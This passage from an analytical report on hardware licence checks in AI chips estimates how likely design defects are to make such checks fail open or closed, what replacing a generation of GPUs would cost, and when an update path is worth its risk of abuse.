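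The maker could not replace only some of the chips if their licence check had a logic mistake. If the chips rejected licence 256, they would all stop together, and the maker would have to replace all of them or none. If they accepted old licences, owners would not complain, so the maker could not use complaints to find out who was using the flaw.

AMD's Barcelona server processor, by contrast, had a logic mistake in the circuit that keeps recently used memory addresses. The mistake could halt the machine, and The Register reports that it delayed the chip by six months. AMD offered a firmware workaround that turned off part of the circuit, which made the processor safe to use but slower. Customers accepted the slowdown because it prevented crashes. If a licence check fails open, letting the chip run without a valid licence, the owner has no such reason to install a workaround.

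If the maker had built in a way to turn off the licence check, customers whose chips had wrongly stopped could run them again within days. But turning it off would end enforcement on every chip of that stepping, perhaps permanently.

### Replacing one generation of AI chips

AI chips cost far more than the parts in these cases, and their makers already have trouble producing enough of them. A future 2 nm AI chip, the same size as Rubin and made in the same numbers, provides a basis for estimating the cost of a full replacement.

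Nvidia's target for 2026 is 1.5 million Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, its AI chips), according to Lapedus. Lockwood reports that a Rubin GPU contains two pieces of silicon, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That limit is 858 square millimetres, so about 60 pieces fit on a standard wafer. If half work, a wafer yields 15 GPUs. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) puts the price of a 2 nm wafer at $30,000.

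The price of a finished GPU is less certain, because Nvidia mostly sells complete systems. In March 2024, Huang said a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and the calculation uses the upper figure. Nvidia told investors in late 2025 that it expected to keep about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so a $40,000 GPU would cost it around $10,000 to make.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
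| Wafers needed | 1.5 million GPUs ÷ 15 per wafer | 100,000 |
| Cost of the wafers | 100,000 × $30,000 | $3 billion |
| Cost of making the GPUs | 1.5 million × $10,000 | $15 billion |
| Value of the GPUs if sold | 1.5 million × $40,000 | $60 billion |

The wafers are only a fifth of the production cost. Much of the rest is memory and packaging, which the maker would also have to pay for again. Rubin's memory is in the same package as its processor, so a technician cannot simply swap the flawed silicon and keep the rest.

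If factories had capacity to spare, replacing the chips would cost the maker about $15 billion, plus shipping and labour. If factories were full, the cost would be closer to $60 billion, because each free replacement would displace a GPU the maker could have sold. The second figure is more realistic at present, given the shortages Lapedus reports in both the most advanced manufacturing capacity and advanced packaging.

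Nvidia could survive a bill of that size, which would be about 60% of the $96.2 billion in revenue it reported for one quarter of 2026. A smaller chipmaker might go bankrupt, leaving its customers with flawed chips that nobody was obliged to replace.

### Factory time and lost computing

Making 100,000 replacement wafers would occupy all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity for about five weeks at the rate projected for the end of 2026. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* estimates that rate at about 90,000 wafer starts a month, though it warns that the figure is uncertain. At the 30,000 a month that TechNode expected for the end of 2025, the replacements would have taken more than three months.

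But TSMC divides its output among many customers. A company that took a year to make the original chips would need another year to replace them at the same rate. Borecraft expects capacity for 2 nm and its immediate successor to grow 70% a year through 2028. If the company's allocation grew as fast, then a year later it could replace a year's production in about seven months, provided it had enough memory and packaging.

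Suppose the mechanism fails closed and all 1.5 million GPUs stop on the same day. The respin takes six months, and the company then ships replacements at a steady rate over the following year. Owners wait an average of one year for each replacement, so they lose 1.5 million GPU-years of computing in total.

If factories were already full, each replacement chip would take the place of a new GPU for another customer. The world would still be 1.5 million GPUs short after all the flawed chips had been replaced, and the shortage would have shifted from their owners to customers waiting for new chips.

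If the mechanism fails open instead, owners can keep using their chips until the replacements arrive. The shortage builds gradually as the replacements take factory time from new chips, reaching the same 1.5 million after 18 months. Even if every owner cooperates, the rule goes unenforced on the average flawed chip for a year.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A GPU price of $60,000 would raise the larger bill to $90 billion, and a yield above one half would reduce the number of wafers needed. Less computing would be lost if the mechanism slowed chips instead of stopping them. New masks add little to the bill in any of these cases, since a $40 million mask set is less than 0.3% of the $15 billion cost of making the replacements.

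### Why owners might keep flawed chips

An owner whose chip has wrongly stopped will want a replacement at once. These owners would contact the maker themselves, so it wouldn't need to search for them. The maker's difficulty would be deciding who got replacements first, which might matter a great deal to a hospital or an air-traffic service.

A chip that fails open still works for its owner. Exchanging it means shutting down equipment, paying technicians and giving up the freedom to ignore the rule it was meant to enforce. Most owners of flawed Pentiums kept them, even though exchanging them would not have taken away any such freedom.

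Even a high return rate might not be enough. If owners returned 99% of the 1.5 million flawed GPUs, 15,000 would remain, which is enough for the kind of secret project Petrie has in mind. The owners most likely to cooperate are large, law-abiding companies, whose chips were probably the least dangerous.

The regulator has some leverage if the flawed chips still need new licences. If a meter misses one kind of multiplication, the allowance still runs down as long as the owner's programs use some operations that the meter counts. The regulator could then refuse to renew the licence until the owner exchanged the chip. With the licence 7 mistake or the sleep fault, the owner never needs another licence, so the regulator doesn't have this leverage.

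Other ways of getting owners to return their chips don't depend on the flawed circuit. The maker could offer a faster chip in exchange, which would appeal even to owners who valued the flaw. The government could make future purchases conditional on returning the old chips, and inspectors could check serial numbers against sales records. These measures would work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but hardly at all on someone who had smuggled one large batch and did not plan to buy more.

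### How a short working life limits the cost

AI chips lose value quickly because better ones arrive often. Nvidia now aims to release a new design every year, and large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over roughly five or six years. A maker may therefore be able to settle with owners of recalled chips for less than the full price of new ones.

If engineers find the flaw two years after the chips were sold, the respin takes six months and deliveries take a year, the average chip will be three years old when its replacement arrives. If chips lose value evenly over a five-year life, that chip will retain two-fifths of its original price. Paying owners for the remaining value would cost $24 billion instead of $60 billion. The maker could also send fewer replacements. If one new GPU did the work of two old ones, 750,000 would be enough.

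A chip's short life does less to limit the loss if the mechanism fails early. The chips that reject licence 256 would stop working after little more than eight months, before delivering most of their value.

It also does less to contain a mechanism that fails open. A cloud company retires old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and floor space, but a secret project that cannot buy new chips would keep running the old ones until they failed. Honest owners who replaced their flawed chips might sell them second-hand, and a buyer who knew about the flaw could then acquire thousands cheaply. To prevent this, the regulator would have to know about the flaw before the sales began and require owners to destroy the chips.

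## Estimating the chance and expected cost of a defect

Replacing a generation of AI chips could cost tens of billions of dollars, but how much that matters depends on how likely it is. Nobody has yet built a hardwired licence check like Petrie's, so there is no known failure rate. An estimate has to start from design mistakes in other chips, and some of its inputs are guesses.

### Five numbers multiplied together

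Engineers write a mechanism in some number of lines of RTL and make some number of mistakes per thousand lines. Checking removes most of them before manufacture. Some of the rest make the mechanism fail open or fail closed, and some of those have no workaround. Multiplying the five numbers gives

λ = thousands of lines × mistakes per thousand lines × share that escape × share that break the mechanism × share with no workaround

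λ (lambda) is the average number of serious, unrepairable defects in a mechanism of this kind. If mistakes occur independently of each other, the chance of having none is e^−λ, where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−λ. For small values the two are almost the same: a λ of 0.01 means a 1% chance. For larger values they differ. In 2011, Adir, Copty and colleagues, in *A Unified Methodology for Pre-Silicon Verification and Post-Silicon Validation*, reported that close to half of chips needed unplanned extra tapeouts because of functional bugs. A chance of one half corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 such bugs per chip.

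### Evidence for each number

**Size.** According to Bentley, the Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL, or roughly 42 transistors per line. At that rate, the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for a security block would take about 950 lines. The true figure is probably higher, because much of a processor is cache memory, which uses many transistors and little code. *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models find flaws in open-source hardware blocks. Its examples average 3,760 lines, and the largest has 46,790. The estimate below uses 2,000 lines for a small block and 25,000 for a large feature.

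The estimate assumes 8 mistakes per thousand lines of code. Intel recorded 7,855 bugs in the Pentium 4 before tapeout, which is at most 7.9 per thousand lines. SemiWiki repeats a much higher rule of thumb of 15 to 50 per thousand lines in any programming language, including RTL, but that range may include mistakes that engineers correct before anyone records them.

The estimate assumes that 2% of design bugs escape ordinary testing. *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* counts 109 published Pentium 4 errors, 1.4% of all the bugs then known. For the original Pentium, *VLSI-1 Class Notes* (2018), a set of university slides, reports 800 bugs before manufacture, and Intel's 1995 list had 21 errata, or 2.6% of the combined total. Both percentages leave out bugs that nobody had found or published, and some that Intel corrected between tapeout and sale.

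The share of mistakes that escape has to be consistent with the assumed number of mistakes per thousand lines. A higher estimate of 30 mistakes per thousand lines implies that a smaller share escaped, because the Pentium 4 had only 109 published errors. The product of the two numbers is better known than either one. It was about 0.1 published errors per thousand lines for the Pentium 4, and the estimate here gives 0.16 (8 mistakes per thousand lines × 2% escaping).

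The best evidence on formal verification comes from Intel's Core i7, where three bugs escaped from a formally verified cluster. If that cluster had 300,000 lines of code, a typical size, the rate was 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or roughly 0.1% of the mistakes its engineers would have made at the Pentium 4's rate. The designers of a first licence check would lack the years of earlier proofs that Intel built on, so the estimate uses 0.2%.

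**Share of defects that break the mechanism.** Ah-kiow and Tan (2024), in *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, classified 170 RTL bugs that OpenTitan's developers had found and fixed. They judged that 90 (53%) could affect security, most often in the cryptography blocks. Of these 90 bugs, 34 could expose secrets, 47 could corrupt data or behaviour, and 43 could make something stop working, with some bugs in more than one category.

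A licence check that stores only a public key has no secrets to expose, so only corruption and stoppage matter. Only 34 of the 90 bugs involved secrets, so at least 56 must fall into those two groups, which puts the relevant share between 33% and 53%. Hicks and colleagues found a much lower share for whole processors, about one in eleven. The estimate uses 50% for a small block, where nearly every line implements the rule, and 30% for a large feature.

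*RemembERR* found no suggested workaround for 28% of AMD's errata and 36% of Intel's, while the shares in Intel's two lists from July 2026 are 59% and 70%. The estimate puts the share of defects with no workaround at 60% for a large feature and 90% for a small hardwired block, because a small block has almost nothing to adjust, apart from what the regulator can do by changing the licences.

### Three cases

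The table applies these numbers to a large feature checked by ordinary testing, a small, formally verified block, and a proved block that a maker reuses after years in the field. Ranges are in brackets.

| Input | Large feature, ordinary testing | Small block, formally verified | Proved block, reused | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of lines | 25 (10–50) | 2 (1–4) | 2 (1–4) | Assumed, guided by real designs |
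| Mistakes per thousand lines | 8 (5–15) | 8 (5–15) | 8 (5–15) | Measured on the Pentium 4 |
| Share that escape | 2% (1–5%) | 0.2% (0.1–2%) | 0.065% (0.02–0.5%) | Measured for ordinary testing, otherwise assumed |
| Share that break the mechanism | 30% (10–50%) | 50% (30–80%) | 50% (30–80%) | Assumed, guided by OpenTitan |
| Share with no workaround | 60% (30–100%) | 90% (70–100%) | 90% (70–100%) | Measured for processors, assumed for small blocks |
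| λ | 0.72 | 0.014 | 0.005 | |
| Chance of at least one defect | 51% (11–96%) | 1.4% (0.4–17%) | 0.5% (0.1–5%) | |

The ranges in the last row assume that errors in the five inputs are independent and partly cancel out. If all five inputs were at their worst values at once, the results would be higher.

The escape share for the reused block rests on two guesses. The first is that years of use expose three-quarters of the mistakes the proofs missed. The second is that engineers rewrite a tenth of the block to connect it to the new chip, and that the new lines are no less likely to contain mistakes than those of a new block. Bentley reports that reuse introduced a mistake at Intel, where rerunning the Pentium 4 proofs on the first processor derived from that design exposed a complex floating-point bug. Field use may expose fewer mistakes than the estimate assumes, since some processor errata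 survived 11 generations and owners have little reason to report a licence check that fails open.

For the small block, the escape share affects the chance of a defect far more than any other input. Varying it across its range, with everything else fixed, raises that chance from 0.7% to 13%. Varying the size raises it from 0.7% to 2.8%, and no other input raises it above 2.7%. An escape share of 2%, the top of the range, means that the proof adds nothing to ordinary testing, perhaps because the engineers proved the wrong rule. For the large feature, size and escape share matter about equally, and each can change the chance by about 50 percentage points.

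### A check against OpenTitan

A recent search for bugs in OpenTitan suggests that these figures may be too low. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that read security code, argue over possible flaws and write tests to demonstrate them. In one $146 scan of 23,500 lines of OpenTitan's RTL, the agents reported five previously unknown security bugs, and the project's maintainers confirmed all five.

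The model would predict only one or two defects that break a mechanism. At 0.16 escapes per thousand lines, 23,500 lines would contain about four. In the model, 30% of these would break a mechanism, or 53% using Ah-kiow and Tan's broader count. The five found are also a minimum, because a single scan misses some defects. With the same language model, the agents found only 10 of 34 known security bugs in Caliptra's firmware.

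On the other hand, MacDonald and colleagues count missing protections against physical attack as bugs, even if nobody has shown how to exploit them. They also scanned the current source code, which may differ from the chips on sale. If a 2,000-line block had confirmed security bugs at OpenTitan's rate and 90% of them had no workaround, λ would be 0.38 and the chance of at least one bug without a workaround would be 32%. If proofs removed nine-tenths of those bugs, the chance would fall to about 4%, which is nearly three times the estimate in the table but well within its range.

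Scans this cheap should also lower the chance of shipping a defect, because designers can run them before tapeout. With a stronger model, the agents found 17 of the 34 known firmware bugs. A scan that caught half of the remaining mistakes in a licence block would halve λ. Anyone who obtained the design after sale could run the same scan to look for a way round the licence.

### Where independence fails

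The formula treats defects as independent, but a single misunderstanding can cause several. In Bentley's breakdown of the Pentium 4's bugs, 11.4% came from miscommunication, 9.3% from problems in defining the processor's internal design, 4.4% from poor documentation and 2.8% from features defined late. If defects come in groups, more designs have none for the same average. For example, if the large feature's defects came in threes, the average would still be 0.72, but the chance of having any would fall from 51% to 21%.

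The estimate is also too optimistic because multiplying the shares assumes that mistakes that break the mechanism are no more likely than others to escape testing. Testers are more likely to miss a check that accepts old licences than an ordinary bug, because it causes no crash and prompts no complaints.

A wrongly stated rule can also make every proof that depends on it useless. Suppose the small block has a one in ten chance of this. Its chance of a defect would be 13% if the rule is wrong and 1.4% if it is right, or 2.6% overall. Allowing for a mistake in the specification therefore nearly doubles the estimate.

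### Ten thousand copies of one mistake

Petrie's thousands of security blocks protect a chip well against damage to individual blocks. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, and an attacker with a laser has a 99.9% chance of disabling each one without harming the chip. The chance of succeeding with all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

That calculation works because each attempt can fail separately. A design mistake is in every block from the start, so the chance that a chip has a mistake is 1.4% whether it contains one block or 10,000.

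Using several different designs helps only if their mistakes are different. Suppose the small block's 1.4% risk is split evenly between failing open and failing closed, and a chip mixes three designs by separate teams. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of all three failing open would be about 1 in 2.7 million. But the teams would work from the same rules, and in the Core i7, three of the five bugs that the proofs missed came from incorrect specifications. If 60% of the risk comes from a shared specification, the chance that all three fail open is about 0.4%, and adding more designs hardly lowers it. The chance that at least one fails closed also rises, from 0.7% with one design to 1.3% with three.

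The same reasoning applies to a whole generation of chips. If each of 1.5 million chips had an independent 1.4% chance of being flawed, about 21,000 would be flawed, and the maker could keep that many spares. If the chips share a design, there is a 98.6% chance that none are flawed and a 1.4% chance that all 1.5 million are. The expected number of flawed chips is the same, but no stock of spares would cover a flaw in all of them.

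A regulator faces a similar choice between one approved block and many private ones. If ten chipmakers each design a block with a 1.4% chance of a defect, the chance that at least one block has a defect is about 13%. If all ten use one approved block, the chance falls to 1.4%, but any defect then affects every company's chips.

### From a chance to a cost

Engineers often quote a rule that a bug costs ten times as much to fix at each later stage. The university slides that give Intel's bug counts also include a table of this kind, running from $1 to $1 million over seven stages. Albin, in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, looked for the evidence behind such tables and found no public studies of hardware that support the ratio. The idea seems to come from software projects of the 1970s. Albin accepts that the general trend resembles what happens on real projects, but a calculation for AI chips needs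 actual costs:

expected cost = (chance of discovery before sale × cost of a respin) + (chance of discovery after sale × cost of the cheapest adequate response)

On the earlier figures, a respin costs about $134 million, with $40 million for masks and $94 million for a three-month delay for every customer. After sale, the cheapest adequate response to a defect with no workaround is usually to replace the chips. Replacing 1.5 million chips that are three years old when their replacements arrive was estimated earlier to cost $24 billion. Nobody has measured how often engineers would catch such a defect between first silicon and sale, so the table uses an assumed rate of 50%.

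| | Chance of a defect | Expected cost | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large feature, ordinary testing | 51% | $6.2 billion | $4,100 |
| Small block, formally verified | 1.4% | $173 million | $115 |
| Proved block, reused | 0.5% | $56 million | $38 |

For the small block, the expected cost is about 0.3% of the price of a $40,000 chip. It would be $72 per chip if replacing the chips cost $15 billion, and $287 if replacing them cost $60 billion. For the large feature, the expected cost is about a tenth of the chip's price, which would be hard to justify for a feature most customers do not want.

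Nearly all of the expected cost comes from defects that engineers discover after sale. For the small block, respins account for only about $1 million of the $173 million. If extra testing of the first chips raised the share of defects caught before sale from half to three-quarters, it would save about $85 million on the small block and $3 billion on the large feature. Delaying the launch by three months to do that testing would cost $94 million, which is slightly more than it would save on the small block but far less than it would save on the large feature.

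These sums leave out some large costs. Albin lists missed sales, legal liability and damage to a company's reputation as potentially much larger than the engineering bill, but the formula includes only missed sales. It also omits the cost of any misuse of chips that fail open before they are replaced. If a regulator let such chips run until they retired, the maker would pay nothing and the public would bear the risk, but the formula would wrongly show this as the cheapest response. The formula also assigns no cost to a defect that only evaders ever discover.

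### When an update path is worth its risk

An update path lets the maker repair a defect without new silicon, but someone could misuse that path to disable the rule or the chips. If p is the chance that a serious defect is discovered after sale, and A is the cost of responding to it in a hardwired mechanism, the expected loss without an update path is p × A.

Suppose updates could repair a share r of such defects at negligible cost. Let a be the chance that someone abuses the path during the chips' life, and M the loss if they do. With the path, the expected loss is (1 − r) × p × A for the defects that updates can't repair, plus a × M for abuse. The path is worth having when this total is less than p × A, which happens when

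a < r × p × A / M

If successful abuse would also force the maker to replace every chip, M equals A and the condition becomes a < r × p. The maker should then accept an update path only if abuse is less likely than the path being needed and working.

Sarangi and colleagues give a rough value for r in *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware*. They propose circuits that detect the conditions that trigger a known error and then intervene, for instance by changing the instructions or undoing recent work. They calculate that these circuits could patch 69% of the Pentium 4's errors and 78% of those in AMD's Athlon 64 and Opteron, with no loss of function or speed. A licence block would need its own version of the circuits, and owners would have to install the patches, so an r of 70% is optimistic unless updates are compulsory.

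For the large feature, p is half of 51%, or about 26%, so the break-even chance of abuse is 0.7 × 26%, or 18% over the life of the chips. Over five years, that is about 4% a year. The break-even chance for the small block is 0.5% in total, or 0.1% a year, and for the reused block it is about 0.03% a year.

An update path for a large feature only has to be reasonably secure. Requiring several parties to sign each release, as FlexHEG would, could plausibly keep the chance of serious abuse below 4% a year. The small block's threshold is too strict for anyone to confirm from experience that an update path meets it. Showing with 95% confidence that abuse happens less than once in a thousand years of service would require comparable products to complete a combined total of about 3,000 years of service without a case of abuse.

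Real update code has a worse record. The 34 known bugs that MacDonald and colleagues used to test their agents were in 37,000 lines of Caliptra's main firmware, and its developers fixed them all between April and October 2026. One, rated high severity, let an attacker bypass authentication when updating a companion controller's firmware. This bug shows that an update path can contain the kind of mistake it is meant to correct, but it doesn't give a rate of abuse, because a flaw is not an attack and Caliptra's developers could repair this one.

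The threshold changes if abuse costs more or less to deal with than a defect. If the maker can regain control of the path and undo half the damage, M is half of A and the small block's threshold doubles to 1%. If an attacker could stop every chip at once, M could be far larger than A and the threshold would fall.

The threshold also rises if updates can fix problems other than design mistakes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone breaks the mathematics behind the licence signatures during the chips' life, and updates could switch the block to another method 70% of the time. That raises the small block's threshold by 1.4 percentage points, to 1.9%. On these numbers, the risk of broken cryptography would be a better reason than errata to give a small block an update path, provided its designers had included the circuits for a second method.

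### Can data from processors describe a small block?

A supporter of hardwiring could object that processors are a poor source for these numbers. Many processor bugs arise because hundreds of features interact while the chip reorders instructions and shuts parts of itself down to save power. A licence block has one function, a handful of states and rules that fit on a page, so it should have fewer mistakes per line of code as well as fewer lines.

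Bentley's breakdown of the Pentium 4's bugs allows a rough test of this objection. Typing slips and carelessness caused 12.7% of them. Adding miscommunication, missed special cases, poor documentation, faulty starting values, features defined late and misread specifications brings the total to 45%. People could make any of these mistakes in a block of any size. If the small block avoided every other kind, its mistakes would fall from 8 per thousand lines to 3.6, and its chance of a defect from 1.4% to about 0.6%. That chance would fall further if proofs work better on three simple rules than on Intel's 2,700 microinstructions, as they should.

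But some mistakes don't become rarer as the block shrinks. A block needs a specification and a connection to the rest of the chip whether it has 200 lines of code or 20,000, and either can be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that engineers leave a rule out of the specification or connect the "stop" signal to the wrong circuit, the total chance of a defect can't fall below 1%, however few lines they write.

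Small projects also tend to get less careful checking. Smaller designs succeeded on the first attempt less often in the 2014, 2016 and 2018 surveys, and Siemens suggests that analog circuits and less mature ways of checking are to blame. The small block's 0.2% escape share therefore depends on someone paying for Intel's level of proof on a circuit that brings in no revenue, rather than on the block's size. Requiring a formal process may not be enough, because in the 2018 survey reprogrammable-chip projects that followed safety standards did not clearly let fewer bugs through.

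The objection means the small block's figure could be too high or too low, but it doesn't change the order of the three cases. On the central estimates, a large feature checked only by testing is about 36 times as likely to contain a serious defect as a small proved block. The choice between hardwiring a small block and making it updatable is much closer. Leaving cryptography aside and assuming a 1% lifetime chance of abuse, the two options have the same expected cost when the block has a 2.9% chance of a defect. The central estimate of 1.4% favours hardwiring, while the 4% suggested by OpenTitan's bugs favours an update path.
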